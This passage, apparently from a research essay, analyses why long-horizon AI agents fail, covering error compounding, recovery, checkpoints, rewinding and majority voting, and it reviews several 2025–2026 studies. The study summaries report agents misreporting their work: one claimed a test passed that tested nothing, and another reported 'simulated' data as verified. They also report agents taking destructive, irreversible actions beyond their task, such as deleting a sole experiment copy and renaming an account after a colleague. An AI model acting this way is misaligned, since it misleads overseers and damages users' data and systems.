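The curves differ just as much for very long tasks. At 100 times the 50% horizon, a METR-style curve on which each doubling halves the odds gives a success rate of 1%, while the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 1 in 59,000. Nobody has the data on tasks that long to choose between them.

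Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be low, like a human's. Instead, the fit gave it the same k as the other agents and a λ close to the human value. Ord is puzzled by this and suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to conclude much from.

### Why a falling hazard need not mean improvement

METR's data can't show whether agents get better at a task as they work on it, because METR records whether each run succeeded, not when it failed. Hamilton and Ord inferred the hazard at minute 40 by comparing short tasks with other, longer tasks. Their hazard curve would fall in the same way even if agents never improved during a run, provided tasks differed in how likely an agent was to fail at each step.

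Suppose half of the tasks have a constant error rate of 0.1% per step, the other half have a constant rate of 5%, and any error is fatal. After 100 steps, 90% of the runs on the easy tasks and 0.6% of those on the hard tasks survive, for an average of 46%. After 1,000 steps, 37% of the easy runs and practically none of the hard ones survive, for an average of 18%. Someone who saw only the 46% and assumed a single constant error rate would predict 0.04% at 1,000 steps, which is nearly 500 times too low.

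The average hazard across surviving runs falls from 2.55% at the start to 0.13% after 100 steps, although no individual run's hazard fell. The runs on hard tasks failed and dropped out, so nearly all the survivors were on easy tasks. Ord had described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay, noting that the hazard could be constant for every task without appearing constant in the total.

METR's tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Across all the agents and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian find that the runs all succeeded or all failed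 in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

So a 50% horizon mostly means that an agent can do roughly half of the tasks of that length, not that it has an even chance at each one. For many of the others, trying again doesn't help. Small random slips piling up would not explain this well. An agent that fails the same two-hour task six times out of six is more likely missing some knowledge or making the same wrong choice every time.

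A mixture could also explain why k is lower for people. METR hired many different contractors, and a mixture of people and tasks is more varied than a mixture of tasks alone. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but the difference between 0.37 and 0.6 isn't enough to show that. Separating the two explanations would require a record of when each run went wrong, for the same kind of task.

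### A study that found faster decline

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim the opposite, that success falls faster with length than it would at a constant error rate. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total.

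The paper bases its headline claim, that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts, on two of the ten models. It treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant rate predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, on long ones, but the actual figure was 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 0.535^2, or 28.6%, on medium ones, but the actual figure was 12.1%.

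The same calculation on their averages for all ten models gives a different picture, if very long tasks count as eight times as long as short ones:

| Tasks | Average success | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.3% | |
| Medium | 59.8% | 58% |
| Long | 50.5% | 34% |
| Very long | 52.1% | 11% |

Averaged over ten models, success at first falls about as fast as a constant error rate predicts, then much more slowly, and then it stops falling. Averaging models with different error rates would flatten the curve by itself, so it is fairer to test each model separately. On long tasks, eight of the ten did better than a constant rate predicts. GLM-4.5 Air fell short by about two percentage points, well within its margin of error, and only Qwen3 30B fell clearly short. Mistral Nemo, the other example in the argument, succeeded on 12.1% of long tasks, against a predicted 8%. On very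 long tasks, all ten models beat the prediction.

Six of the models fell below the prediction on medium tasks, which gives some support for a steep first drop. The study's own numbers don't support the rest of the headline claim.

A constant failure rate fits even worse when task length is measured in human time. Every long task takes a person at least six times as long as any short one. If the failure rate per human minute were constant, a model's success rate on long tasks could be no higher than its success rate on short tasks raised to the sixth power. All ten models exceed that limit, which averages about 36% across them.

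Khanal and colleagues also claim to prove that positively correlated errors make the success rate fall faster than (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. The proof can't be right, because concentrating the same number of errors in fewer runs leaves more runs without errors. If 1% of runs fail at all 100 steps and the rest make no errors, the success rate is 99%, but their formula gives an upper limit of about e^(−50).

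Khanal and colleagues also report that runs on longer tasks fail earlier, which they take as a sign that one error leads to the next. With GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. A more natural reading is that the longer tasks were harder from the start, since a run that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors.

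None of this contradicts Sinha and colleagues' evidence that errors can cause more errors. Self-conditioning just doesn't produce a faster-than-geometric decline in these data.

### Minutes, steps and difficulty

Longer tasks in METR's suite differ from shorter ones in more than length. METR says the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent spends on it. Each task must be a coherent unit of work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

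That example is the purest case of compounding error. An agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems would almost certainly get some of the thousand problems wrong, but this would have no effect on its time horizon. METR has in mind tasks more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task may take longer because it has more steps or because some of its steps are much harder, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

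Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve that could take any shape in which difficulty never decreased with time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. If failures came from a fixed risk per human minute, a 30-minute task would instead carry fifteen times the risk of a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with log time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

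They also estimated each model's general ability from which tasks it solved. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure models' general ability well without accurately showing how success depends on task length. The longest tasks in the suite they analyzed take about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that.

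Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can take an agent different numbers of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. If each call has a 2% chance of a fatal error, an agent completes a 6-call task 89% of the time and a 20-call task 67% of the time. In their results, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones in document processing, and from 0.90 to 0.44 in software.

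Even if the error rate per tool call were constant, the hazard per human minute would vary from task to task, so any suite that mixed the two kinds of task would show a falling hazard. The sharp collapse that Hou and colleagues measured is more informative than METR's gentle slope, because a mixture of constant rates can't produce such a collapse and the tasks in that study differed almost only in length. Nobody has yet run an equally well-controlled test on the debugging job, where the agent gets new evidence from the system after every fix.

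## Feedback, retries and checkpoints

LeCun's formula assumes that no later step can repair an error, but an agent debugging a program can find a mistake and fix it. Feedback and checkpoints make that assumption false even if every error is independent of every other. People often reply to LeCun that feedback stops an agent's errors from being independent, but that is the wrong premise to attack. Suppose a typist hits a wrong key at random, once in every hundred strokes on average, and checks the screen after every word. Checking makes the errors no less frequent or independent, but the finished page can still be perfect because the typist can backspace and retype.

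### A run that the agent can repair

Wang and colleagues add repair to the compounding-error calculation. In their model, a run is always sound, contaminated or failed. A sound run contains no uncorrected error, a contaminated run contains an error that the agent could still fix, and a failed run can no longer succeed. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes sound again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

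The average number of steps before a run fails follows from this:

1. In a sound run, an error takes 1/q steps to arrive on average.
2. The run then stays contaminated for 1/(r + b) steps on average, and this spell ends in failure with probability b/(r + b). It therefore takes (r + b)/b errors, on average, to end a run.
3. Multiplying the number of errors by the time each one takes gives

mean steps to failure = (r + b)/b × (1/q + 1/(r + b)) = (q + r + b)/(qb)

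Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with assumed values of q = 3% and b = 5%. If the agent never repairs an error (r = 0), the average run lasts 53 steps. If it has a 50% chance of repairing a live error at each step, the average run lasts 387 steps. The agent makes errors equally often in both cases, but with repair it takes eleven errors on average to end a run instead of one.

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Mean steps to failure | Not yet failed after 100 steps | Not yet failed after 1,000 steps |
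|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 25% | 220 | 64% | 1% |
| 50% | 387 | 77% | 7% |

Repairing errors lengthens the average run as much as avoiding them. With r = 5%, the agent repairs half of its errors before they become fatal, and its average run lasts 87 steps, exactly as long as if it made half as many errors and repaired none.

Survival still decays exponentially, but more slowly. With r = 50%, the chance of failing at each step settles at about 0.26%, compared with 3% without repair. So if e in LeCun's formula means the rate of unrecoverable errors, it is about 0.26% here, even though the agent goes wrong on 3% of sound steps.

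The exponential decay comes entirely from b. Miranda proposes testing a rival to LeCun's formula that has no failed condition, so a run only moves between on course and off course. As the run gets longer, its chance of being on course settles at r/(q + r), which is 94% for q = 3% and r = 50%, instead of falling to zero. The disagreement with LeCun is therefore about how many errors become permanent.

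Both versions assume that an error is equally likely to be repaired however long it has been there. This is doubtful, because an old error may have spread into many files, and a model that reads its own mistakes may go on to make more.

### Starting again from a saved state

An agent can also throw away bad work and try again. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, the per-step reliability is 99%, and any error ruins the attempt. About one attempt in 23,000 is flawless. If the agent learns whether it succeeded only at the end of each attempt, it needs about 23 million steps on average. If it notices each error immediately and restarts from scratch, it still needs about 2.3 million.

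Suppose the agent stops every 50 steps to run a test. If the test passes, the agent saves a checkpoint, and if the test fails, it goes back to the last checkpoint. A stretch of 50 steps has no errors 60.5% of the time, so it takes 1.65 tries on average, or about 83 steps. The whole task has twenty stretches, so it takes about 1,650 steps.

The gap widens quickly as tasks get longer. A 2,000-step task takes about 3,300 steps to finish with checkpoints and about a trillion without them. With checkpoints, the total grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially, even though the model is no more reliable. Testing also adds to the total. If each test takes as much work as ten steps, the best spacing between checkpoints is about 27 steps, and the 1,000-step task takes the equivalent of about 1,800 steps.

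This calculation assumes that the test catches every bad stretch. If it wrongly passes 10% of them, the chance that all twenty accepted stretches are good is 28%. If it wrongly passes 1%, the chance is 88%. Errors that slip past the test compound in the way LeCun describes, so how far a checkpointed agent can act depends on the quality of its tests as well as its steps. Voting and proof checkers provide better tests for some kinds of work.

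The calculation also assumes that the agent can restore the saved state completely, and that each retry succeeds or fails independently of earlier tries. There is reason to doubt the second assumption, because in METR's data, repeated runs of the same task by the same agent mostly either all succeeded or all failed. An agent that always misunderstands the third stretch of a task will keep returning to the second checkpoint and failing again.

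### Errors in runs that succeed

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, using seven models from 2025 in three scaffolds. A language model drafted labels for each run and two people checked them. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Only about 177 runs, or 10% of the total, were free of observable errors. Assuming that every error leads to failure would therefore have predicted a 10% success rate instead of the actual 34%.

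Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in runs on desktop and web tasks. Language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked them. Without help, agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. Part of the gap between desktop and web tasks may be an artifact, because the web runs came from a different model and scaffold, and their records lacked screenshots that would help show whether an error was repaired.

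Newer models repaired more of their errors. On desktop tasks where all three of the models compared made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, repaired 64.4%. If every unrepaired error ended the run, the older model would make 1.8 errors per run on average, including the last, and the newer one 2.8. At the same error rate, the newer model would get about 60% further.

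However, 20.6% of the runs that contained errors and repaired none of them still completed the task. Runs that repaired only some of their errors did no better, at 18%, while runs that repaired all of them completed it 60% of the time. Successful runs repaired 71.9% of their errors on average, and unsuccessful ones 37.8%. Some of this difference must come from task difficulty, since errors are easier to fix in tasks that are easier to complete.

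In Zhao and colleagues' data, the error that decided a failed run typically came early, at step 7 of 27. The agent then typically had one more step in which it could have recovered, although 239 of the 1,184 failed runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues called a run unrecoverable from the point after which they saw no correct recovery, so a better agent might still have recovered.

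The first visible sign of trouble typically came only around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to change into the folder of a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. Twenty-one steps after the error, it tried to save the work to the repository and got a message that the folder wasn't a repository. A single command at step 3 to print the current folder would have saved the run.

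### Evidence that nobody used

Wang and colleagues read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models, called agents, divide up a task and message each other. In 68 of the runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 others, at least one agent received the evidence but none mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

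An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. In 34 of those runs the agents responded, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the fault, though four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it, so the agents soon ran into the same problem again.

These figures come only from failed runs. For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. A fault that the agents had completely removed could hardly have qualified, so the finding that no response removed the fault is close to automatic. The agents did repair some errors in these runs. Human labelers had marked a decisive error in most of the runs, and in 11 of them Wang and colleagues placed the fault later, mostly because the agents had fixed the error that the humans marked.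 The annotator was a language model, and no one has yet checked all of its labels against human ones.

The finding about unused evidence is sturdier, because the way the runs were selected doesn't guarantee it. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. These figures exaggerate the difference, because Zhao and colleagues counted only responses that came before a run was beyond recovery. A failed run typically reached that point at step 12, before the typical first sign of trouble, while a successful run never reached it.

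In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 successful and failed agent runs on real software repairs, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led the task away from a solution. Agents still solved the task in 343 of the runs with such a mistake, or 30.5%.

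Language models then judged whether the agent had noticed. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When it did, it was usually reacting to an error message. When nothing had visibly failed, it caught its own mistake in only about one run in seven.

### Correction with and without outside feedback

Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software repairs but only 19% of the command-line tasks. In software repair, the agents failed to catch the mistake by reasoning alone 76% of the time, but failing tests exposed it and passing tests confirmed the fix. On the command-line tasks, the agents usually noticed the mistake but still failed.

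Within each kind of task, noticing an error made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software repair, they recovered 76% of the time either way, and on command-line tasks they recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. This suggests that agents mostly lack a way to tell whether a proposed fix has worked. But Rahman and colleagues didn't vary the feedback for a fixed set of tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of task, and they call the comparisons between domains directional.

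In *SecondChance*, a controlled experiment, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) took 129 errors that agents had actually made in simulated customer service, in sequences of user requests, and in personal apps. They restored the situation just after each error and had different models continue from there. The models got either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of the wrong action, or a repair plan.

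For most models, the notice and the location changed almost nothing. In the customer service tasks, runs corrected 9 of 455 errors unaided, 11 with a notice, 14 with the location and 54 with a plan. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, corrected 21% of errors unaided and 43% with a plan. A full recovery also required finishing the task and, in customer service, telling the user about the error. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with a plan. Most of the twelve models did far worse, and all but GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini were open-weight, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

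This is a much lower rate of repair than Duan and colleagues found, probably because the errors are harder to see. A city typed into the wrong box on a website shows up on the screen at the next step, but enabling roaming on the wrong phone line returns a message that the change succeeded. Wang and colleagues cite a test with deliberately faulty tools whose results fit this explanation. Agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

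The models in Dokme and colleagues' study also had to continue from a transcript that, in most cases, another model had produced. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors had no fix, found a working fix for 57, and couldn't determine whether the rest were fixable. On the fixable errors in the customer service and user-request tasks, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan.

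In the user-request tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction. Task success is a poor guide to whether the agent corrected the error. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained.

Asking a model to look again at its own work does little without new evidence. Rechecking the previous total hardly helped the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running sums, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which self-correction lowered accuracy. Wang and colleagues also describe agents fixing a slider in a plotting program. One agent ran a test script that opened a window nobody could click on, so the script tested nothing. The agent still reported a successful test, adding that the output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it,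 declared the fix tested and finished. The planner had checked the report but had no evidence except what the other agent had supplied.

### Rewinding in practice

Some builders now give agents a rewind command. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the transcript and the files at every call to the model. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the transcript and files to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent carry on.

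One of their examples shows why it matters which point an agent returns to. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then build a catalog of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed for use in tests. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog tool with a wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with valid images.

- An agent that simply continued made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. It ended with 9 of 10 requirements met.
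- An agent that restarted from scratch after each failure got the original files back every time and lost the finished repairs every time. After 26 attempts it had met 8.
- The agent that rewound went back to just before the catalog step. It kept the repairs, recovered the files, used the right setting and met all 10.

On a benchmark of 82 long engineering tasks that the team built, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% when it continued after a failed check and on 87.8% when it could rewind. The team also took 50 runs that had ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement, and restarted each from its stuck state with a prompt to try a different approach. Of these runs, 8% recovered by continuing and 30% by rewinding.

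When the team restored the transcript but not the files, leaving the agent with a transcript that didn't match the files it was working on, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. When they restored without the note about the failed attempt, success was 51.2%, also below the rate with no rewinding, as one would expect if failures are often repeatable mistakes instead of random slips.

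Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their 95 failed runs. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, they placed the fault in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They based these judgments on transcripts, and nobody reran the agents to check them. Zhuang and colleagues' note is meant to prevent such repetition by changing the information the agent has on the next try.

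The gains elsewhere are smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks, rewinding raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting lowered it to 70.8%. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar system, which decides when to intervene, which checkpoint to resume from and what the agent should remember. It improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over earlier methods.

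These improvements are useful, but much smaller than the difference between 23 million steps and 1,650. The arithmetic assumes a perfect test after every stretch. Zhuang and colleagues' benchmark came close to that by reporting the first failed requirement to the agent after each submission. They acknowledge that their system relies on this kind of outside validation to recognize that a run has stalled. An agent can often get such a check when writing software, by running tests, but usually not when negotiating a contract.

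### What a restore leaves in place

Zhuang and colleagues' system can restore the files in the agent's workspace, but it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. Restoring files would not have reversed the change made by the agent that renamed its own account after Alex Turner, the colleague it was supposed to question. The company directory then listed two people of that name, and the agent's question went to another colleague, Mike Chen.

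Suppose the software had noticed the problem and restored the agent to its state before the renaming. The account would still have the new name, Mike Chen would still have the message, and the agent would have no memory of either. It would look up Alex Turner, find two entries, and have no way to know that one of them was itself. To recover fully, the agent would have to rename the account back, which it could have done through the same administration page, and write to Mike Chen to clear up the confusion. Engineers call these actions compensation. They work only if somebody has a record of what the agent did and an opposite action exists.

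Retrying can make things worse. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, it can't tell whether the payment went through. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Ordinary software attaches a unique key to each request so the receiving service can detect and ignore repeats. In LIMBO, another benchmark they cite, such a key lowered the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. But an agent rewrites its request each time, and the text may change slightly. If the software derives the key from that text, the changed request gets a different key and the service treats it as a new payment. Wang and colleagues also cite security researchers who got restored agents to pay twice.

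In imitation-learning theory, one ruinous action was enough to bring back the quadratic bound. In the recovery model with q = 3%, b = 5% and r = 50%, the average run falls from 387 steps to about 190 if one error in ten cannot be undone and causes immediate failure. Even if the agent repaired every other error on the next step, the average would be only about 340.

The real share is unclear. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs of their user-request tasks state by state. In nine, they could pinpoint when repair became impossible, and each time it happened at the erroneous action itself. In 14, the error was still fixable when the run ended. Wang and colleagues' 95 runs can't be used to estimate the share, because none of them changed a shared or outside system.

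An irreversible action doesn't necessarily make a run fail. Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, of which 75% were irreversible. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. In one run the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the task, which the benchmark scored as solved. Of the runs that counted as solved, one language model judged that 3 had included an irreversible, destructive action, and another judged that 14 had. An estimate of b from success rates would miss all of these actions.

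## Voting and outside checks on single steps

Some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone the way a file change can, so it is safer to stop a wrong step before anything depends on it. The software around the model can do this by requesting the same step several times and acting on the answer that wins a vote, or by checking the step with a test that doesn't rely on the model's judgment.

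### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of voting for early computers, whose parts sometimes failed. He lectured on it at Caltech in January 1952 and published it in 1956. In the written lectures, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, starts with a part that stores a single yes or no by feeding its output back into itself. If the part flips its answer with probability ε on each cycle, the chance that it still holds the right answer after s cycles is

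1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)^s

With ε = 1%, that is 57% after 100 cycles, hardly better than a coin toss.

His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and feed their outputs into a "majority organ", a part that outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the majority organ itself fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output is at most

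ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The term 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong, when each is wrong with probability η. With η = 10% and ε = 1%, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7%, a second reduces it to 1.4%, and further rounds settle at about 1.03%. The error can't fall below ε, because the final output always comes from one part that can fail with probability ε. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting raises the error toward 50%.

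This requires the three copies to fail independently. If they always fail together, the vote in this example turns a 10% error into 10.8%. Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that the error stays below ε + 3η, and that limit rises with every operation. He also warned that errors can stop being independent when outputs return to the parts that produced them, since it is possible that the machine "remembers its mistakes" and perpetuates them. He proposed shuffling the lines between stages to prevent this. A language model that reads its own transcript has the same problem when it copies its earlier errors.

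Von Neumann's first version of the scheme needed far too many parts, because every further step in a calculation tripled the number. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 of them. His second version sent each signal along a bundle of lines and repeatedly pushed the bundle back toward its majority value. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, bundles of around 20,000 lines were enough for every case he considered. That was still impractical in 1952, but modestly larger bundles were much more reliable. In one of his examples, going from 14,000 lines to 17,500 made failure 1,600 times less likely.

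### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied voting to a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their system, MAKER, plays the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20. In an earlier test, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

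MAKER handles each move separately:

1. The software sends the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the position that results. The model sees nothing else of the history.
2. If the answer is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, the software throws it away and asks again.
3. The software counts each remaining answer as a vote, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
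4. The winning position goes into the request for the next move.

To see how well this should work, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. This is the worst case for a given p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every right vote with a wrong one gives a sequence that ends with the rival k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so those are the odds that the right answer wins, and the chance of winning is 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For a flawless run, the right answer has to win at all s steps:

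P(flawless) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99), the odds that a move is correct are 99 to 1 with a single vote and about 970,000 to 1 when the winning answer must lead by three votes (k = 3). Over 1,048,575 moves, a three-vote lead leaves about one expected error and a 34% chance of a flawless run. A four-vote lead raises the odds to 96 million to 1 and the chance of a flawless run to 99%. Without voting, that chance is practically zero.

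The table gives the smallest k that makes a flawless 20-disk solution at least 90% likely, according to the formula.

| Reliability of one vote | Lead needed (k) | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 91% | 200 |
| 90% | 8 | 98% | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 99% | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

The average number of votes per move is about k/(2p − 1), so a task with s steps takes about s × k/(2p − 1) votes in total. The error rate per step must be well below 1/s. Each extra vote in the required lead k multiplies the odds of a correct choice by p/(1 − p), so k only has to grow like the logarithm of s, and the total number of votes grows like s ln s. When p = 0.99, each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 99. A task of 1 million steps then needs k = 4 and a task of 100 million steps needs k = 5, so a task a hundred times as long takes about 125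 times as many votes.

Voting works here only because each vote is on a single move. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and matching votes would take a very long time to appear. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, and 1,000-move calls would cost more than 10,000 times as much as single-move calls.

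The 20-disk run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Based on its error rate on a sample of moves, k = 3 was the smallest lead that would give at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, that means the model got fewer than about 0.4% of moves wrong. MAKER then completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using more than three million calls.

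The model's error rate also stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. In Hou and colleagues' letter-shifting and arithmetic problems, the error rate per position rose with length, but the model had to produce the whole answer itself. Each MAKER call receives only one arrangement of the disks and the previous move, so it has no long history to track.

### What the experimenters supplied

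Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy in every request. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They also chose how to divide the task into steps. Each step of the puzzle has exactly one right answer, so the software can compare votes by checking whether the text matches. Because they knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate and choose k before the expensive run.

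The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle perfectly. They chose it to test whether a model can follow clear instructions for a very long time, not whether it can come up with them. On that narrower question, the result is convincing. LeCun's formula assumes that an error at any step stays in the output, but here a model that made thousands of mistakes still produced a million-step run with no errors.

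The researchers also tried having models divide the task into steps. In a preliminary experiment, some calls split a multiplication into smaller problems, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. The experiment applied voting to the plan as well as to the individual steps, though planning a multiplication is much simpler than planning a software project. The researchers say the central open question is whether important problems generally break into steps this small.

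The safety benefit of dividing work so finely is less clear than Meyerson and colleagues suggest. They think it would make AI safer because each call receives very little information and a small model can do the job. But a model given only one move of a harmful project can't tell that the project is harmful, so it can't refuse.

### Voters who make the same mistake

Voting helped much less on the running sums that Sinha and colleagues tested. They had the model Gemma3 12B answer each turn several times without written reasoning, then took the most common answer. Together, the repeated answers used as many tokens as the model would have spent reasoning. Voting made the runs only slightly longer, and spending the same tokens on one chain of reasoning worked far better.

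Two differences probably explain most of the gap. In the running sums, every voter read the same growing transcript, including any earlier mistakes, while each of MAKER's calls started fresh from the current position. MAKER's model also wrote out its reasoning before each vote, which made it right nearly every time. Voting amplifies whatever answer the model already favors. Without written reasoning, the models Sinha and colleagues tested couldn't reliably add even two numbers to the total in one turn, so on that version of the task the correct answer often didn't have a majority.

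When a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, raising k makes the vote less accurate. By the formula, if the model picks the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote is right 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% of the time with k = 4.

A few steps like this are enough to ruin a long run. If one move in 100,000 had this problem, the average error rate per move would rise by only 0.0006 percentage points, too little to notice in a test of 10,000 moves. But a 20-disk solution would contain about ten such moves, and voting with k = 3 would get all ten right in about one run in 2.6 million.

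MAKER came closer to failing from shared errors than its perfect score suggests. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both of two independent attempts. In the full run, however, Meyerson and colleagues found many more moves whose first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce. Most of these came from long or badly formatted answers. Past about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten, often because the model had misread the position and was contradicting itself. The team had at first used a program to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding these answers instead hardly changed the average error rate but removed many of the shared errors.

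Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The model sometimes misread which end of a list of disks was the top of the stack, and moved disk 13 onto a peg that already held much smaller disks. Two wrong answers made this illegal move and differed only in how they wrote down the resulting position. Because the software compared answers exactly, it split the votes for the illegal move between them. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the experimenters drew more samples.

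Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the request for each vote or using different models, so that voters are less likely to share a mistake. This resembles von Neumann's shuffling, and it should help with errors caused by quirks of wording, but not with a false belief that every model picked up from the same sources. Voting on whole tasks looks even less promising, because when METR runs the same agent on the same task repeatedly, the runs mostly either all succeed or all fail.

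### Letting a proof checker decide

A mistaken majority does not affect an outside checker's result. In mathematics, the checker can be Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from what came before. Most published proofs skip steps that a reader can fill in, so someone first has to formalize the proof, which means rewriting it in Lean's language with nothing left out.

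A good checker also works with a much weaker model than voting does. If an agent proves a step correctly in one attempt out of a hundred, it will need a hundred attempts on average to get a correct proof, as long as the checker rejects every bad one. Voting would usually fail for this agent, unless its wrong answers were nearly all different.

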